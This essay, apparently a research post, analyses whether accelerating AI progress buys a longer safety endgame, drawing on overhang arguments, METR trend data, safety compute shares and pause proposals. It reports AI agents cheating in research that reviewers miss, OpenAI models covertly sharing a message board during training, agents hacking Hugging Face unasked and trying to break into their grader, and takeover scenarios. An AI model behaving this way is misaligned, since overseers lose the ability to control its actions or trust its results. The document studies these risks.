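Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AIs to be harder to find than mistakes made by humans. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for hidden goals, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Reviewers will also have far more research to check, and may hurry.

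A large amount of evidence can also give false confidence. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a one in three chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 59,000. But if all ten papers depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10 per cent. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

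Having other agents do the checking does not yet solve the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that agents could not locate cheating in research well enough. A year close to AGI could therefore produce far more research than an earlier year without making people much better at deciding whether a system is safe. The extra research could even do harm if it persuaded a developer to release a dangerous system.

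### Values of k for different kinds of research

The evidence supports a high k for some kinds of research and a low one for others. The ranges below are rough judgments comparing a year of the endgame with a year like 2026.

| Kind of research | Plausible k | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that appear only in the strongest systems | More than 10 | Researchers can do little before they have the system |
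| Known faults with reliable tests | 2 to 10 | Agents will improve, but they are already useful |
| Theory and new concepts | About 1 | Each step waits for the one before, unless AI can do the steps faster |
| Choice of design, training and recruitment | Below 1 | People need time to benefit from the results |
| Judging whether a system is safe | Unknown | Researchers have better evidence, but more errors that are hard to find |

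Ord's and Christiano's factor of ten is therefore reasonable for some research, but too high as an average for the field in 2026. For research on faults that people can already measure, k might be about five. Bringing the endgame forward by a year would then help only if it made the endgame more than ten weeks longer.

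## Whether an earlier start slows the final stretch of progress

Altman expected an early AGI to bring a slower takeoff because fewer chips would be idle. But he called this "compute overhang", a term with two meanings that can support opposite conclusions about whether an earlier start slows takeoff.

### Idle chips and wasteful algorithms

Hardware overhang is computing power that developers could use for training but haven't. Algorithmic overhang is the gap between the computing power the first AGI uses and the amount better algorithms would need. The first AGI will probably use computing power inefficiently. If somebody then finds algorithms that need a hundredth of the computing power, the same data centre can run a hundred copies, or a much more capable system.

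Suppose AGI would take 1,000 units of computing power with today's algorithms, 100 with the algorithms available in five years, and 10 with the best possible algorithms. The leading developer has 1,000 units today and will have 10,000 in five years.

| | Units available | Units AGI needs | Hardware overhang | Algorithmic overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 1,000 | 1,000 | None | 100-fold |
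| AGI in five years | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold | 10-fold |

Someone who worries about idle chips would rather have AGI now. Someone who worries about AI quickly improving its own algorithms would rather wait.

Multiplying the two overhangs gives the total room for sudden progress, which is 100-fold now and 1,000-fold in five years. This total equals the available computing power divided by the least that AGI could need, so it grows as chips accumulate. That supports Altman's argument only if the developer reaches AGI with few chips. Suppose today's algorithms needed 10,000 units instead of 1,000, and the developer reached AGI early by having ten times as many chips made. No chips would be idle, but the algorithms could still improve 1,000-fold, so the total would be as large as after waiting five years.

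One person who discussed Altman's argument in 2023 was no longer sure which kind of overhang Altman meant, and thought short timelines clearly implied less algorithmic overhang. This makes sense if AGI comes early because it is easy to build, since better algorithms can save less computing power when a system needs little to begin with. But hurrying doesn't make AGI easier to build, so this reasoning doesn't apply if AGI comes early because developers hurried.

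### Guessing which bottleneck comes last

Byrnes doubts that anyone can guess the order of the bottlenecks. He also thinks the hardware overhang is already massive, writing in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that "the horse has already left the barn". If he is right, there are already enough chips for a fast takeoff, and hurrying would not change that, while waiting would only add more. His view is more plausible if AGI needs a new kind of algorithm than if it comes from larger versions of today's models, which use enormous amounts of computing power.

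In a 2024 discussion of Altman's plans for chips, one participant used two thought experiments to show that faster progress alone doesn't make takeoff slow. If a century of technical and intellectual progress happened overnight, people would have extremely powerful AGI the next day, and takeoff would be as fast as imaginable. If everybody on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on, takeoff would be no faster than if they had stayed awake. An early start slows takeoff only if developers speed up everything except the last thing they need, which then takes a long time.

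The record since 2019 suggests that few people could have identified the right bottleneck in advance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Anyone trying to use up the easy progress early would have needed to know that much of it lay in collecting and filtering text. However, these results come from small training runs and easy tests, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

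### How much ChatGPT sped things up

ChatGPT's release is a past example of acceleration. Within two months, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In early 2023, a critic of Christiano's essay on RLHF argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

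The critic put total investment in AI that year at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano replied that, on those figures, $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which might bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He suspected that the people ChatGPT drew into the field mattered more than the money.

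The critic thought that money attracted by ChatGPT went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that it counted for three to five times as much. By Christiano's conversion, that would make the $10 billion worth about three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than this. Apart from that possibility, the critic's and Christiano's estimates differed only by weeks.

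Neither of them estimated how much this would slow later progress. If k is five, losing one to four weeks is worthwhile as long as the endgame lengthens by more than one to six days. A gain that small is quite plausible, but nobody could detect it.

Conjecture objected to treating small accelerations as harmless, because they would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned that way. Twenty projects that each brought AGI forward by one to four weeks would together bring it forward by five months to a year and a half. Conjecture also doubted that somebody else would soon have done the same work, because before ChatGPT the few researchers at the leading edge faced little commercial pressure.

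Conjecture's main example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has the model reason step by step to get a better answer. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then began training models to reason this way, which made them much more capable. Conjecture thought this delay had greatly slowed progress, so publicising the technique earlier to avoid an overhang would just have sped AI up.

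The example shows that an overhang can last for years and give researchers more time while it lasts. It doesn't show whether companies later made up all of that time, as Christiano's argument requires. Conjecture is more convincing on the standard of proof. Companies earn money and prestige from capabilities, and any one group can speed them up without asking the others, so people will argue for acceleration more often than is justified.

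### Whether progress slowed after ChatGPT

If an early push uses up the easy improvements, progress should later slow down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

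METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January using more and longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added harder tasks and found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
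| METR, January 2026, from 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

Progress therefore sped up after ChatGPT. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), an earlier analysis using METR's tasks, also found that progress had sped up, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. It found no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

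The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets. Such a slowdown would be a clear case of developers using up room for progress. But the November estimate of tenfold growth a year matches the rate the post had already reported.

The exact figures depend on the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set and 89 days with its newer one. In the newer set, METR measured how long people took on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for such uncertainties and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

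Even a 10 per cent error in a doubling time of 110 days adds up to about five weeks over a year. That is more than the effect Christiano attributed to ChatGPT, so neither an effect that small nor any slowdown that followed from it would be visible in the trend.

A larger effect would also be hard to see, because Christiano was comparing actual progress with progress in a world without ChatGPT, which we can't observe. In that world, companies might have had less money and made slower progress throughout, or they might have started spending later and then advanced even faster than they actually did. The trend is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which an early push uses up the easy improvements and progress visibly slows within a few years. It doesn't show whether progress would have been more abrupt after a later start.

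### Two years of delay followed by a jump

The pattern in OpenAI's own figures looks much more like an overhang. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the company's own code.

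Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The earlier rate was low because pretraining had almost stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering.

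One explanation for the jump is that OpenAI used up an overhang. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved the problem, it would then have been able to apply two years of research at once and train several larger models in quick succession on computing power that had since become available. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

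If gw is right, solving the problem in 2024 would have spread the same improvement over two years. That is the best recent support for the idea that progress people put off arrives more suddenly later. But it also shows how hard the idea is to apply, because OpenAI did not choose the delay and was already trying to scale up pretraining. An earlier solution might also have given it better models to help with its next round of research, so it could have reached its 2026 level sooner and continued from there.

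The jump in pretraining also did not produce a matching jump in overall ability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break in their trends. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem. Another reason may be that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, a limitation discussed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. An overhang in one part of AI development may therefore matter less when other parts keep improving.

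There is also some doubt about the loss data. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

### Whether AI researchers will run out of computing power

In the final stretch, AI systems will do much of the work of improving AI. They can supply a great deal of research labour, but they need computing power for their experiments. If labour cannot make up for a shortage of chips, progress will have to wait for factories to make more, and takeoff could last for years. If it can, AI systems could use up the algorithmic overhang in months.

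Ajeya Cotra describes both possibilities on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In the fast version, AI that can fully automate AI research leads to systems far beyond human ability within months. Those systems then need months, weeks or days to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow version, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else that AI development needs, so the same transformation takes years.

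Cotra adds in a note that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait before it begins. Altman hoped instead for a short wait and a slow takeoff. A shortage of chips tends to produce a long wait and a slow takeoff, because it slows progress both before and after AGI.

In Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson frames the question in terms of r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of AI research effort. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes algorithms 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, efficiency grows only 1.7-fold, and each further doubling takes longer than the last. In his illustration, once AI has taken over the research, progress with r above 1 shoots upwards within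 five to eight months without any new chips.

Estimates of r may be too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Past improvements look larger because companies were also buying more chips, and the supply of chips would hardly grow during a takeoff. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a new model with three times last year's computing power, and last year's algorithms would have needed ten times last year's computing power to match it. That looks like a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, but if the new algorithms had used only last year's computing power, the gain might have been 2.5-fold.

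With those numbers, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and there would be no runaway progress. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he thinks companies measure their algorithms every few months, too short a time for computing power to grow much. But nobody outside the companies can check this, and even a small correction could matter if r is close to 1. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

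There is also some direct evidence on whether labour can make up for computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not have surprised METR. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

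Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the strongest views about bottlenecks, which some economists hold. Research labour had grown faster than before while computing power had not, and under a strict bottleneck the extra labour would have made little difference. He still thinks computing power could become a limit later, and the evidence for runaway progress "could go either way".

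But the speed-up at Anthropic may have a different cause. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capabilities also became about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year after OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's faster progress is weak evidence about whether AI labour can replace chips.

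Takeoff could be fast even if computing power becomes a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers, even if companies stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly. Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress does not keep accelerating, so six years of progress would take two or three.

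The effect of an earlier start depends on what limits progress. If the limit is the supply of chips, reaching AGI earlier, with fewer chips, could lengthen the final stretch. If AI can keep improving its algorithms on existing chips, an early AGI with inefficient algorithms has more room to improve, and the final stretch may be short despite the early start. Hurrying is therefore most likely to lengthen the final stretch if that stretch would have been fairly long anyway.

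### Altman's plans for more chips

In February 2024, a year after Altman argued that an early AGI would leave less of an overhang, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. Even 1 per cent of that would have nearly doubled global spending on chipmaking equipment. Critics pointed out that more chips would bring AGI forward and make more computing power available during takeoff, which Altman had treated as a danger in his own argument.

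Defenders of the plan said that the danger comes from chips piling up unused. They argued that if companies use each new chip for AI as soon as it is made, the companies get immediate feedback and capability rises steadily. One defender added that investors would spend trillions on chips anyway once somebody had built AGI, so Altman only wanted to start earlier. But the same person conceded that this would make takeoff faster, though perhaps still slow enough for people to react.

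The same defender thought the new chips would be too specialised to run a very different kind of AI, so they would not add to the danger from a sudden discovery. The reply was that factories make whatever sells best, so some of the new ones would make general-purpose chips, and competition in specialised chips would push older factories to do the same.

The critics are right that Altman cannot use the overhang argument to defend a large increase in chip production. The argument supports using existing chips sooner, and its strength depends on how much of the available computing power developers have left unused. He could still argue for more chips on other grounds, such as the benefits of AI or keeping production in friendly countries, but anyone relying on a chip shortage to slow takeoff has a reason to keep chips scarce.

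### Whether the endgame has already begun

Byrnes doubted in 2023 that the final stretch had begun, because he thought developers still needed important new insights to reach AGI. By late 2026, several people who follow the question closely expected the remaining steps to take about a year.

Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once one exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report on Anthropic, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029.

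Christiano has also changed his advice. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in November he predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This fits the turning point he described in 2023.

There is also evidence that models still lack important abilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that cannot judge which questions are worth investigating cannot yet do the full range of human intellectual work. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where nobody can quickly check the answer.

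These weaknesses make it unlikely that AGI already exists, but the endgame starts before AGI arrives. If the forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, the leading companies are in the endgame or about to enter it. If the forecasts are wrong because judgment is much harder to automate than programming, there may be a few years left before the endgame starts.

Suppose that half a year of the interval remains, the endgame will last two years, and a year of safety research in the endgame is worth five ordinary ones. Safety researchers would then get the equivalent of 10.5 ordinary years of work. If developers make all progress 25 per cent faster, the interval shrinks to 0.4 years and the endgame to 1.6, and the total falls to 8.4. Nearly all of the loss comes from the shorter endgame. Safety researchers would break even only if the endgame still lasted slightly more than two years, which would require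 something to delay developers by about five months during the endgame.

A chip shortage could slow the final stretch of progress, but it would probably have done so even without an earlier start. The main new way to speed up progress in 2026 is to let AI do more of the research, which could also make the final stretch fast.

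## Whether the time gained would be spent on safety

Even if an early start made the endgame longer, developers could use the extra months to build stronger models instead of doing safety research, and that would shorten the endgame again. The extra time would improve safety only if the leading developers were willing to hold back and were far enough ahead to do so.

### Whether early leaders are more careful

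Altman expected developers to coordinate more easily if AGI came early. Similarly, the commenter on Byrnes's essay supposed that safety would get a third of automated research if the endgame began at the start of 2023, but only an eighth if it began two years later.

Those fractions come from counting companies, since Anthropic was one of three leaders and would become one of eight. This treats the companies as equal in size and assumes that Anthropic's AI systems would work only on safety while the others' would do no safety work. The commenter expected OpenAI and DeepMind to do some safety research too, which would put the starting share above a third, but did not guess how far above.

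New competitors have reduced the lead more slowly than in the example. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies are competing, but almost four years later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still have the strongest public models.

It is less clear that these three are careful. Companies that speak openly about the dangers of AI can still miss dangerous behaviour in their own systems. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board for months during training. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

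A careful company might still do better than its rivals. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does, and concluded that Anthropic would be wrong to stop on its own. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, its presence raises the overall chance from 60 to 70 per cent. But if its presence also intensifies the race and lowers both figures by ten points, the overall chance falls back to 60 per cent. The calculation is also about staying in the race, which a company can do without trying to make AGI come sooner.

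### Safety's share of staff and computing power

The share of a developer's work that goes to safety is easier to check than the developer's intentions. A 2023 estimate put the number of alignment researchers worldwide at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning systems smarter than people had about seven members, in a company of about 400.

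In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on how to control superintelligence 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promised amount was fixed, so if the company's total had then grown tenfold, it would have been only 2 per cent of the new total. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power, and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

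In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. It estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its own research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers one week at one company, and it may understate the effort, since some safety research needs many people and few chips. Still, it is far below what the commenter assumed by counting Anthropic as wholly devoted to safety.

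This figure changes the example's result. Suppose all three leaders use 6 per cent of their research computing for safety, and five newcomers of the same size use none.

| | Three leaders only | Three leaders and five newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give 6% to safety | 6% | 2.3% |
| Leaders give 25% to safety | 25% | 9.4% |

The newcomers cut safety's share of the total by more than half, as the commenter feared. But if the leaders raised the share of their own computing that goes to safety to 25 per cent, safety would get a larger part of the total than before the newcomers arrived. In this example, how the leading companies use their computers therefore matters more than how many rivals they have, and they can change that use without bringing AGI forward.

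Safety research's share of computing power also affects k, the value of an endgame year compared with an earlier one. If computing power is what limits safety research and that share halves during the endgame, k will be about half of what it would otherwise be. A company under pressure from rivals might well cut the share just when the research is most useful.

Even if safety received a large share of resources, they could go to the wrong work. One commenter worried that companies could justify giving alignment research more computing power only if it was easy to automate, and that work on the central problems might not be.

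### How developers can spend a lead

A company with a lead can stop improving its best system, test it and make it safer, and then resume before a rival overtakes it. Bostrom compares this with pauses that governments impose.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The front-runner spends its lead | A rival catches up | The pause is too short |
| One government stops its own companies | The government lifts the ban | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, a ban that lasts too long |
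| Governments agree to stop everywhere | They end the agreement, or some of them cheat | Secret projects, a permanent ban, oppressive enforcement |

Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. If the case for caution is very clear, the next company to catch up may also agree to stop, which would extend the pause. But eventually enough competitors will catch up that the pause ends.

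A government ban can stop a country's companies for longer. Bostrom thinks the risk of the ban lasting too long depends on how it came about. He thinks officials who imposed it for technical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who did so under pressure from a mass movement against AI. A rule that lets companies continue once they meet safety standards might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

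An international ban with strict inspections would keep companies from moving their work to another country, but it would also stop development everywhere, even if the ban turned out to be a mistake. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement for the case where American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems are about to appear. Either side would fall behind if it paused alone, so both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

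Only the first of the three kinds of pause requires one company to be ahead. Anyone who argues for speeding up to gain time for caution is therefore arguing for that kind, which is the shortest and least certain.

### How long the leads are

Bostrom writes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that its lead is a small number of months. Amodei says, in a November essay quoted by StanislavKrym, that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend when it needs it.

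American AI companies have a longer lead over China than any one of them has over the others, so they could use that lead for safety work only if they slowed down together. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI would pass it long before a Chinese company did.

Even a three-month lead would give safety researchers little time. If a company normally devotes 6 per cent of its research computing to safety, devoting all of it to safety during a three-month pause would add as much safety computing as the whole research programme uses in 2.8 months. The company could add the same amount in about 15 months, without a pause, by raising safety's share to 25 per cent. A pause would let researchers study a stronger system, but the larger share would give them longer to do work in which each step depends on the last.

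### Speeding up to build a lead

Some people want careful AI companies to speed up so that they have a larger lead to use for safety work. In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued against what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that people at AI companies who think their work could end the world should stop and tell everyone why. He wanted to keep another plan available. Under that plan, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the good companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, work on its safety, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

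Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that racing in order to stop later is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate. Both groups believe that they are the good side and so should get there first. This similarity does not refute the plan, but it creates a practical problem, because rivals cannot easily tell a company that intends to stop later from one that is simply racing, and they will respond to both by going faster.

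How much faster decides whether the plan helps. Suppose a company brings AGI forward by a months and its rivals keep up with a fraction f of that advance. Its lead grows by

a × (1 − f)

If the company spends all of its extra lead on safety, the net gain in ordinary months is ka(1 − f) − a. This is positive only if f is less than 1 − 1/k. When k is five, the plan fails if rivals make up at least 80 per cent of the advance.

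| Advance | Share that rivals make up | Extra lead | Net gain in ordinary months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months | +24 |
| 6 months | Two thirds | 2 months | +4 |
| 6 months | Nine tenths | 0.6 months | −3 |

Even this overstates the case for the plan, because every safety researcher loses the six months, while mainly those with access to the leader's system can use the pause.

Nobody knows f, but a leader's progress helps its rivals in several ways. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, and can steal American algorithms and models. Faster progress in America gives them better material for both, so Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in America to slow China as well. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that American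 companies had recently made distillation much harder, and that Chinese companies were falling behind as a result. If that is right, better security can lengthen a lead without faster research.

According to CA23, Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then finish the race. Amodei rejects this description. He says his "Race to the Top" works by making good practices attractive to other companies, and does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

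Amodei adds in a footnote that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in first place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes from this that Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place. He thinks that when Anthropic races to lead, it encourages other companies both to adopt its practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that those practices are far from good enough to make up for the added racing.

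### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei did so in September. His reasons were the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

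He also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. He now thinks models have become an excellent source of insight, and that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Christiano's idea of a turning point, though Christiano put it about three years earlier.

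Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like employees have. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November he proposed a law that would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

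Anthropic also acted on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Also on its own, it agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future capabilities.

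Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while the company's other research continued. They estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers can still run experiments and improve their algorithms during those weeks, so most of the work that leads to later systems continues.

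The forecasters expect more from the waiting periods, because these apply to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer period, the forecasters generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Neither period delays it by much, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the one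 or two years he hopes for.

The estimate of two to three days also makes the training delay look like less of a sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where companies are a few months apart, and Anthropic's next product may come six weeks later. But if the forecasters are right, the company has given up only a few days of progress towards the most dangerous systems, and hardly any of the lead it would need when those systems arrive. The delay could still be worthwhile for the security and alignment work done before training starts.

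One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining several models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Evaluators with good access could settle the question.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add up to 84 days. He finds this absurdly little from a company that could stop altogether, and criticises Amodei for making the longer wait depend on rivals doing the same. The 84-day total is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress happens during each wait. But his conclusion that Anthropic should stop whatever others do also needs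 the moral premise that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

### Slowing late without speeding up first

Companies and governments can prepare to slow down during the endgame without making it start sooner. One obstacle is that companies cannot see whether their rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, identify which jobs help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. The company or a regulator can then move computing power away from capability research.

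In their illustration, a company moves most of its capability computing to customers and safety.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |

The company can keep selling its existing models, and sell more of them, so a slowdown need not end its income. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the rapid automated phase of progress by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to negotiate a more lasting arrangement.

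Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could order companies to slow down today with very little setup, but that preparation would make the order more effective and reduce its downsides. The government could start by temporarily halting work on capabilities. Later it could require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Companies would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because rivals could read the results. Alternatively, the government could let companies automate their research only with models at least nine months old.

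Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one leading developer stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other developer follows. The developer could start immediately because it would define the pause to suit its own teams. Irving doubts that promising to stop only once others do would be easier, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing.

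The main objection to slowing down now is that it may waste time that would be more valuable later. One participant in a discussion of ways to delay AGI warned that careful companies that slow down early may use up their leads before the final stage of development. The same person thought that work on standards and coordination was a better way to gain time at that stage. Bostrom says that if a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it matters.

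This is a good reason for a company not to fall behind by slowing down alone, long before the danger arrives. It is a poor reason to speed up, because speeding up can also use up a lead by drawing in rivals, as ChatGPT's release did. If the leading companies all slow down by the same amount, each keeps its place relative to the others, though they would lose some of their lead over any country that did not join. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause now to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have American companies continue as slowly as they could without losing.

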